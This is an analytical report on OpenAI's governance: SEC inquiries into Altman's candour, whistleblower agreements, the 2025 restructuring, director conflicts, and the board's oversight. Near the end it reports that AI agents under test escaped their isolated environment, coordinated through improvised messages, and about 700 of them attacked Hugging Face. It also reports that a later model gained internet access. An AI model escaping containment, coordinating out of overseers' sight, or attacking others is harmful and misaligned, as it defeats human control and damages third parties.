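The prior board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with its members. Directors are not investors, and OpenAI's independent directors held no equity. Even if Altman lied to them repeatedly, that alone would not be securities fraud.

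Directors reportedly believed, for instance, that Altman had given one of them a false impression about whether another wanted Helen Toner off the board. That would be a serious matter for a board, but it is hard to see how it would have helped sell a stake in OpenAI.

The case would be different if Altman had told a prospective investor that a model had passed a safety review when he knew it had not, and the investor cared whether it had passed. There is no public evidence that he did. A lie told only to directors could also reach investors if the directors believed it and approved a document for investors that repeated it.

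The Journal reported that OpenAI officials had pitched investors on a tender offer, in which outsiders buy existing holders' shares, during the inquiry. The deal had recently closed and valued the company at more than $80 billion. The SEC would therefore have had little trouble identifying a sale, but finding a false statement made to the buyers would have been harder.

Rule 10b-5 forbids half-truths, but it usually doesn't require a company to volunteer bad news, so showing that OpenAI kept quiet about the directors' doubts would not have been enough to prove a violation. An investor who asked whether the board trusted Altman and got a false answer would have a much stronger complaint than one who never asked.

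### What WilmerHale's finding meant for the SEC

WilmerHale found that the directors had not fired Altman over statements to investors. This helped Altman because the SEC may have opened its inquiry in response to the directors' accusation, and the directors had apparently not been thinking of investors when they made it.

But the finding could not bind the SEC, which draws its own conclusions from its own evidence. It also concerned the directors' motives, whereas the SEC wanted to know whether investors had been misled.

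OpenAI could have tried to persuade the SEC by sharing what witnesses had told WilmerHale, but that would have risked the legal protection for the lawyers' interview notes, as General Cable's law firm had found. It is not known whether OpenAI shared any of this evidence.

### What became of the inquiry

In August 2024, Senator Charles Grassley asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and for the basis and outcome of each. He set a deadline of 15 August. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

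The most likely explanation for the long silence is that the SEC dropped its investigation or let it go dormant. The SEC doesn't normally announce when it closes one. It may send the company a letter, but a private company rarely has to publish it.

The SEC's priorities have also changed since 2023. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted 313 new enforcement actions in the financial year that ended in September 2025, 27 percent fewer than the year before and the fewest in a decade. It also noted that the SEC had closed several prominent cryptocurrency cases for policy reasons. The enforcement division was shrinking too. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* lists a budget request for 1,178 enforcement staff, down from 1,424 two years earlier. Paul Atkins, the SEC's current chair, has argued that rewarding staff only for bringing cases discourages them from deciding that a case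 isn't worth bringing.

The lack of charges is only modest evidence that investors were told the truth. The SEC may have found nothing, or it may have lacked the staff to keep looking or had other priorities. Investors have also had little reason to complain. By May 2026, private investors valued OpenAI at around $850 billion, so people who bought at a valuation of $80 billion have probably done very well, even allowing for the shares it has issued since.

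The SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, so it would have until November 2028 to sue over a statement made in November 2023.

### The whistleblower complaint

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, about a formal complaint they had recently filed. The complaint was about the agreements OpenAI had its staff sign, and not directly about what the company told investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that Senator Grassley's office received the letter from whistleblowers and shared it.

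An SEC rule forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency of possible securities violations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reported whistleblowers' allegations that OpenAI had barred employees from making such reports, made them give up any whistleblower award, and required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC pays awards of up to 30 percent of the money it collects to encourage people to come forward.

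Kohn (2024), the whistleblowers' lawyer, wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his clients wanted the SEC to investigate both the agreements and any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to report. The second request could have mattered to the investor inquiry because the SEC had sent its subpoena while the old exit terms were still in force. Employees who were subpoenaed would have had to answer regardless of their contracts, but others might have decided not to volunteer useful information.

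In a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald (2024), an OpenAI spokesperson said that in May the company had voided its ban on criticism for all current and former employees. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never used its right to cancel former employees' vested equity.

Correcting the agreements did not rule out a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to change it. The SEC has continued to enforce the rule under its new leadership. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the agency fined the retailer Foot Locker that month over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting wrongdoing. There has been no public report of a similar case against OpenAI.

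The whistleblowers' complaint was probably stronger than any investor fraud case, because the SEC could read the agreements and would not have to prove that anyone had lied. But a finding against OpenAI on that complaint would not have shown whether Altman misled the prior board.

### Questions from Congress and the states

A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked Altman about his investments. Warren and Trahan (2024) requested OpenAI's new conflict-of-interest policy and a list of any investigations by the board's audit committee into his conflicts. They also asked how many reports the new hotline had received and how many had reached the board. Answers would have shown whether the policy and the hotline, both March 2024 reforms, were working.

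They cited two deals. Reddit's share price rose 10.5 percent when the company announced its agreement with OpenAI, adding $69 million to the value of Altman's stake. Altman had also invested more than $1 million in Rain AI, a chip developer, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Neither deal proves that Altman did anything wrong, but the Reddit deal shows how he could gain from an OpenAI contract within a day.

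In May 2026 Republicans took up the same subject. The House Oversight Committee told Altman it was investigating whether startups' backers had used nonprofits' money to inflate the startups' market value. The committee was considering new laws on conflicts of interest and audits. Altman's Helion proposal was an obvious example to examine.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to Atkins. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They expected state pension funds to become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares because the funds hold investments that track the whole stock market. They also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according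 to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, a statement from the West Virginia Attorney General, who signed the letter.

The attorneys general also asked the SEC for more details about Altman's 2023 removal, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal article. Of these later requests, this one came closest to the original accusation about his candour.

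The letters from the House committee and the attorneys general are weak evidence against Altman, because both cited the Journal's April 2026 reporting on his investments. The letters arrived during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, and the committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's work for the government the year before. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor was in a position to know what Altman had disclosed, but he also had reason to defend his own oversight of Altman.

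Other official action in 2026 was about different subjects. In June, several states subpoenaed OpenAI about possible harm to users, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). In October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, after the company's AI agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public", but that accusation is about the company's safeguards, not statements to investors.

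### What a share offering would reveal

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. Most of it is the prospectus, which investors use to decide whether to buy. OpenAI would have to describe its business, its finances, the main risks, its executives' pay and any important legal proceedings.

A company must disclose executives' interests in its deals worth more than $120,000. For a first public share sale in 2027, OpenAI would normally have to cover deals back to at least January 2024. Altman's stake of roughly a third in Helion would be hard to leave out. OpenAI might not have to disclose the Reddit agreement, because the rules generally exempt a deal if the executive's only interest is a stake of less than 10 percent in the other company. Warren and Trahan put Altman's Reddit stake at 7.6 percent.

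An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the SEC must make sure investors understand OpenAI's unusual governance and conflicts of interest. The SEC can demand fuller disclosure, but it does not judge whether a company is a good investment or whether its chief executive is trustworthy. The attorneys general wanted the SEC to keep Altman's alleged misconduct from continuing after a share sale, which a review of the prospectus cannot do.

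OpenAI would not automatically have to reveal what WilmerHale concluded about Altman, but it would have to avoid half-truths. If it told investors that an independent review had supported his leadership, it might also have to explain how limited that review was.

The directors would have a personal reason to be careful, because buyers can sue them over a material false statement in a registration statement without proving intent to deceive. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. Any director who has seen only the published summary of the review would therefore have good reason to ask Taylor what the lawyers told him.

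OpenAI has already sent the SEC draft paperwork for an IPO, a filing that Grinstein (2026) reported on 8 June in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*. But in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying in an interview that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Safety may not have been the only reason. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay after SpaceX's shares jumped and then fell.

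OpenAI must make its registration statement public at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Until then, the SEC's staff can read what the company discloses about Altman's deals, but the public can't.

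## How did the 2025 restructuring change the board's powers?

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a new one, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit that controls it the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation still appoints every director of the business, but investors can now vote to remove some of them. The business's directors must put the mission first only in decisions about safety or security. Dismissing Sam Altman reportedly takes a vote of two-thirds of the business's outside directors, whereas in 2023 it took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board.

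### How OpenAI got there

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. This company would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 after news of the conversion, and she worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit that could fend off a takeover by Elon Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). In April Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that giving up control would violate a duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit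 would stay in control, but that it would still remove the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later it defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (OpenAI, 2025).

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the change of plan. Either could have gone to court to stop the deal, so OpenAI had a strong reason to listen.

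Both attorneys general eventually agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI signed on 27 October. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day, on nearly the same terms. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics behind the April letter counted 20 concessions.

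The restructuring also gave the nonprofit a much larger stake in the business. Press reports had put its old stake at about 2 percent, plus a right to all profits above the caps. The Foundation's initial 26 percent stake in the new company was worth about $130 billion. OpenAI put Microsoft's share at roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

### Who appoints and removes the directors?

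The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which only it holds. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation's 26 percent stake would not be enough to control the Group as an ordinary shareholder.

The word "sole" applies only to appointing directors. Some coverage, including Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, wrongly reported a sole power to remove them as well. According to Not For Private Gain, the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. On the present board of nine, that would be up to three directors a year.

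The other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote, they would have needed about 90 percent of their own votes at the time of the restructuring, which they could not have reached without Microsoft. The Foundation would also choose the replacements. Still, investors could not vote to remove directors in 2023, and a director who angers them now has some reason to worry. Removal will become easier if new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

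The California memorandum does not change how the Foundation chooses its directors. Under the January 2016 bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove others, and the memorandum does not give investors, staff or the public a vote. If the 2016 rule still applies, the directors answer only to each other and to the attorneys general.

### One group of people on two boards

When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI said this overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both boards, all except Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

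The overlap weakens the Foundation's most important power, which is to hire and fire the Group's directors. A director who approves a risky decision at the Group may later have to decide, at the Foundation, whether the people who approved it should keep their seats. Not For Private Gain argued that this power is "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business. The arrangement could even protect them, since large shareholders such as Microsoft could not easily vote them out.

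Anthropic, a rival AI company that went public in November 2026, more clearly separated its directors from those who appoint them. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an independent trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, while the company's founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust has less formal power than OpenAI's Foundation, which appoints the whole board, but unlike the Foundation, it is not made up largely of the directors it appoints.

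The attorneys general asked for two remedies. First, directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This is a little odd, because the compliance officer works for the business the directors supervise. Second, within a year, one more director, in addition to the safety committee's chair, had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

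Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met Delaware's version of that deadline. California's version was slightly different. It called for a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which most naturally meant that someone would leave the Group's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead. This is probably better for oversight, since Christiano never had a vote on the Group's decisions, but it left the number of shared directors unchanged.

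### What each board has to weigh

The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public, and they must always act in support of the mission. The prior board had essentially the same duty, which also applied to the business. The old company's operating agreement put the mission first, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in May 2025.

The Group is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The charter gives the Group the same mission as the Foundation, but on most questions, such as what to charge for ChatGPT or which power company to sign with, the Group's directors may weigh that mission against profit.

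On safety and security issues, however, the Group's directors may consider only the mission. The charter forbids them to take account of shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", which is unusually strict for a company with outside investors. The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. Not For Private Gain criticised the rule for not explicitly covering areas such as lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

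Firing a chief executive may also fall outside the exception. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety or security did not drive the 2023 firing. If the Group's directors stopped trusting Altman today for the same reasons as the prior board, they could probably consider what his departure would cost investors, which the prior board had no duty to consider.

### Who can dismiss Altman?

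According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), bylaws that the company adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors to vote for dismissal. The newsletter summarised a court filing by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. Schizer testified for Musk, but OpenAI's lawyers could easily have shown it if he had misread the company's own bylaws.

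Shopifreaks reported that Altman needed only two allies to survive a vote in May 2026, but under the rule as the newsletter described it, he would have needed three. The Group had six outside directors at the time, so four votes would have met the two-thirds threshold. Two allies would be enough only if the bylaws count Altman's own vote or require more than two-thirds.

Dismissing Altman would now take six votes from the eight outside directors on the Group's board, one more than the five needed for a simple majority of the whole board. This threshold would not have prevented his firing in 2023, because all three outside directors voted for it. Ilya Sutskever's vote would not have counted because he was an employee.

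Moving the decision from one board to the other may matter more, because it leaves out Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who specialise in AI safety.

The Foundation's board can get around the two-thirds rule because it can replace the Group's directors at any time. If it still decides by simple majority, six of its eleven members could remove directors who support Altman and appoint people willing to dismiss him. At least four of those six would have to be members who also sit on the Group's board. This route would take several steps, whereas the prior board needed only one vote, so staff and investors would have more time to organise against it.

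The California memorandum contains no rule on dismissing the chief executive, although the attorneys general had negotiated for months to keep the nonprofit in control. The vote needed to remove the chief executive is an important part of that control. Bonta's office may have seen dismissal as an ordinary matter for the company.

### The power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, belongs to the Foundation's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and it can order changes or halt a release even if a model has passed the company's own risk tests.

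The committee had this authority before the restructuring, under a resolution the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024. The California memorandum added a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend all its meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive.

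OpenAI had to give Bonta's office a copy of the contract, but by September 2026 it had published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution, so outsiders can't tell exactly what needs the committee's approval. The memorandum is clearest about releases. It also covers "model development", so the committee could presumably order a pause in training or testing, but the memorandum doesn't state this explicitly. The omission matters because an unreleased model can also do damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

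Under the memorandum, the Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee is made up of part-time directors who need help with the work, and it could use this term to get its own technical staff. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

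### What the attorneys general secured

Most of the Group's directors must be independent. Under the memorandum, employees and managers don't count as independent, nor does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. But the Group's board itself decides who qualifies. Only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, so Altman can't serve on any of them.

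The Foundation has to give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the Group;
- a change to the Group's mission;
- a charter amendment that takes away its right to appoint directors, or seriously weakens its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Notice gives the state time to hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, and go to court before the change takes effect, but it does not give the state a veto. The list of changes that require notice does not include replacing directors or dismissing Altman. Delaware summarised its own term more broadly, as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

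Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must also be available to Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the Group every quarter. The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. It binds only California and OpenAI, so an employee or a member of the public probably could not sue under it. OpenAI can't withdraw without the state's written consent. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities and could act if the Foundation's directors neglected their duty to the mission.

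| Power or duty | Prior board, November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board controlled the company's management | The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and approves certain major changes |
| Removing directors | A majority of the nonprofit's directors, without cause | The Foundation for any Group director; shareholders for up to a third of them a year |
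| Dismissing the chief executive | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | Two-thirds of the Group's outside directors, according to Schizer |
| Duty to the mission | Came first in every decision | Comes first at the Foundation; at the Group, only on safety and security |
| Stopping a release | Part of the board's general control | A Foundation committee has a specific power to do it |
| Investors' votes | None on directors | Can remove directors but not choose them |
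| State oversight | General powers over charities | The same powers, plus notice, meetings and a written agreement |

### Did the nonprofit keep control?

Jennings and Bonta had good grounds for saying that the nonprofit kept control. No one can join the Group's board without the Foundation's approval, and the Group can't change its mission or sell its main assets without the Foundation's written consent. The Safety and Security Committee's powers are now set out in a contract and in promises to Delaware and California, whereas the nonprofit's board could previously have withdrawn them on its own. Even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, and thought the attorneys general might supervise OpenAI more actively than before.

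The same group, though, called it a "significant downgrade" from the prior board's powers. The old board could overrule management on any subject, while the Foundation can do so directly only on safety and a list of major changes. On other matters, it has to work through the directors it appoints.

The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern AGI. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it. OpenAI could therefore have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Under the new terms, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation has only its ordinary powers over safety and appointments.

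The Foundation's new wealth could also affect its judgment. It will get extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would tempt the Foundation's directors, including those on the safety committee, to favour speed over caution. The old arrangement created a similar temptation, since the nonprofit would have received all profits above the caps.

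Other critics thought the legal details mattered less than the people. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) argued that the nonprofit could still fire OpenAI's leaders in theory, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely because he now had tighter control of the board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That was too strong even then, since the prior board had tried to in 2023. Kolter has since testified that his committee formally asked for delays to two models.

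The 2023 crisis supports part of Weissman's argument. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, described the crisis as the first stress test of OpenAI's original structure, which failed within days. The board at the time had wider legal powers than either board has now, but it could not uphold its most important decision, to fire Altman. The restructuring took away powers that the nonprofit had already struggled to use.

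The power to hold back a model might be easier to use than the power to fire Altman, because a delay doesn't threaten everyone's job as his dismissal seemed to. It is also much narrower, since a committee that distrusted what Altman told it could keep blocking releases but could not replace him.

### The agreements in 2026

OpenAI had not amended the Group's charter by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain checked each commitment against the public record. It rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant": considering only the mission on safety matters, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It questioned the directors' independence partly because of two bankers who joined in July, whose companies are both OpenAI customers. The critics had limited information. For example, they could not confirm that the Group's three independent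 committees existed, but they had no evidence that they did not. The first annual report, due around the end of October, had not yet appeared.

Not For Private Gain listed no case in which either attorney general had enforced the agreements. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's title mentions abatement, an injunction and civil penalties, which are typical of public nuisance and consumer protection cases, so the suit is probably not mainly about the memorandum. But it shows that the state is willing to take OpenAI to court.

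The planned sale of shares to the public could test the agreements more directly. The Foundation can appoint the Group's directors only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and under the memorandum the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. California would most likely get 21 days' notice. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N shares' special powers and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after the sale.

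## Does the board act as an independent check on the chief executive?

OpenAI's directors have delayed at least two AI models and taken Sam Altman off the committee that oversees safety. But no public account clearly shows them overruling him on something he wanted. The closest case is OpenAI's reported refusal to invest in Helion, though it is unclear whether the directors made that decision.

There are usually signs that a board checks its chief executive. Most of the directors have no business ties to the company, they hear about problems from people other than the chief executive, and they sometimes decide against his wishes. He also has to believe that they could dismiss him and keep the company running. A board could meet one of these conditions and still be weak, because directors without business ties may be badly informed or afraid to act.

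### Directors who do business with OpenAI

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time. Altman was one of them, because of his investments. The other five were:

- Bret Taylor, the chair, who runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models;
- Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, whose chatbot platform, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer;
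- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres;
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run Nubank and BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website.

The two banks could probably change their AI supplier fairly easily. Sierra and Quora are more exposed, because OpenAI could hurt them by raising its prices or launching a competing product. Ogunlesi's fund gains if AI companies keep needing more data centres, and OpenAI is one of the largest buyers of computing power. He might therefore find it harder than most people to support a long pause in training.

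These ties give the five directors a reason to want OpenAI to grow, but not necessarily to protect Altman. The directors might even turn against him if he threatened the business. The ties matter most when the mission calls for something that would cost OpenAI money.

The usual remedy for such ties is recusal. D'Angelo, for instance, could leave the room while the board discussed what Poe pays. Recusal works much less well for a decision about whether to slow down AI development, because that decision affects every company on the list. If all five directors with ties recused themselves, only three of the Group's eight outside directors would remain: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Dismissing Altman reportedly takes six of the eight, so at least three directors with business ties would have to vote for it.

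OpenAI does not appear to have said which decisions Taylor, D'Angelo or Ogunlesi have stayed out of. It was more specific about Paul Christiano, who works for the US government. When he joined the board, the OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. This protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI, but does not address the other directors' ties.

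### Who tells the directors what is happening?

The board's main source of information on safety is its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024, with Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as its leaders. Altman would therefore help write recommendations about the safety of products he was responsible for as chief executive.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Zico Kolter. Altman left the committee. These changes were an improvement, although nobody has said whether he objected.

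Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including weapons of mass destruction and chatbots that damage people's mental health. That is a lot of work for part-time directors with no known staff. Kolter confirmed at the Musk trial that the Foundation had hired its first full-time employees only a few months earlier, and its announced hires work on grants and general operations.

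Taylor's testimony suggests he does not see this as a problem. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the business does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This is a fair description of where the researchers work, but the Foundation's committee is supposed to check the business's safety work, and it needs people who can tell when the business's reassurances are wrong.

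For now, the committee seems to rely mostly on what the business tells it. This can still be useful, because directors can slow a release by asking questions, without voting against it. Kolter testified that apart from its two formal requests for a delay, the committee had often asked for more information before a final review, and that this had also delayed models.

He also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. Managers may have gone along because they respected the committee, or because they lost very little by waiting. Without knowing which models the committee delayed, or for how long, it is hard to say how much resistance it would have met over an important product.

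### The exit agreements

The new board faced its first public test in May 2024, two months after it declared full confidence in Altman. Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit terms made departing employees' equity depend on a promise not to criticise the company. Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity.

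The prior board had dismissed Altman because it doubted what he told it, and he was now denying knowledge of terms in papers he had signed. His signature does not prove that he had read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. But the new board could have asked who wrote the terms, who approved them and whether anyone had explained them to Altman. There is no public evidence that it did, or that it knew about the terms before Piper's article.

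OpenAI dropped the terms within days, and management announced the change. The directors may have insisted on it in private, but it is equally possible that public anger alone prompted it and the board played little part.

The agreements, which later led to a complaint to the SEC, may also have kept information from the board. Former employees can describe a chief executive more frankly than people who still work for him, but some who had promised not to criticise the company may have been reluctant to approach a director, even in confidence.

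### Musk's offer

On 10 February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest in OpenAI. Altman turned the offer down on X the same day and joked that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. The board rejected the investors' offer four days later. Taylor announced that the vote was unanimous and that OpenAI was not for sale.

The directors had good reasons to refuse Musk's offer. He ran a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, and a charity has no duty to sell its main asset to the highest bidder. The decision also looks good in hindsight, since the restructuring left the Foundation with a stake worth more than Musk had offered and the Foundation kept its power to appoint the business's directors.

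When Musk made his offer, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control, and the nonprofit would have had to receive fair payment for giving it up. The offer raised a serious question about that price and suggested a minimum. The board does not appear to have published its own valuation or any advice it received, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it considered the offer.

The rejection is weak evidence about whether the board can check Altman, because he wanted the same outcome and a completely passive board would have voted the same way. He had publicly refused before the board did, which made its vote look like a formality.

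### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on computers that were meant to be isolated. The AI agents found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the software platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI didn't realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

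Part-time directors could hardly have spotted an attack that OpenAI's engineers missed, so it is more reasonable to ask whether anyone had told them about the earlier warnings.

OpenAI missed several chances to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first improvised message to 12 May. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Not For Private Gain pointed to another missed chance on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".

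Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. By the employees' account, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time.

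If this is accurate, it was the kind of dispute the Safety and Security Committee should hear. The employees thought the tests were unsafe, the executives had a release date to meet, and the Group's charter forbids its directors from considering investors' interests in safety decisions. But nobody has said whether the emails reached a director, or whether the committee knew about the events of May and June.

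Afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was investigating "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI also said it was regularly briefing the committee on its new security controls. So the directors had a part in the response, though from briefings they learn mainly what managers choose to include.

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. In the summary, the company admits that it failed to act on early signals and promises clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. The summary does not mention the board. A committee that had supervised the investigation could have added its own page on what it had known and what it thought of management's decisions.

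Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the second week of September, according to a TechCrunch report carried by InternetUA. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. The committee has the final say on releases, and OpenAI had released its new model, Astra, the week before.

Astra's release deserved an explanation because OpenAI had concluded that the model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain noted that the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, did not yet specify the safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The committee presumably approved the release, perhaps because it was satisfied with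 OpenAI's extra protections, but it does not appear to have published its reasons.

### Stopping and restarting training

OpenAI slowed its research after the attack. By late August it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It had also paused its largest planned training run, at what it called "significant cost". That run restarted on 28 August.

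OpenAI had to stop again from 20 September to 1 October, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It described this pause in a November post on managing the risks of its most advanced models.

These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI sometimes accepts a loss for the sake of safety, which is what its directors are supposed to ensure. But it's unclear who made the decisions. Kolter's committee might have ordered the September pause, approved a proposal from Altman, or only heard about it. Managers had their own reason to stop, since another escape two months after the first would have been disastrous for the company.

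Staff were also pressing for caution. Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Because employees, regulators and the public were all pressing for caution, it is impossible to tell from OpenAI's pause alone how much influence the directors had.

### Three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

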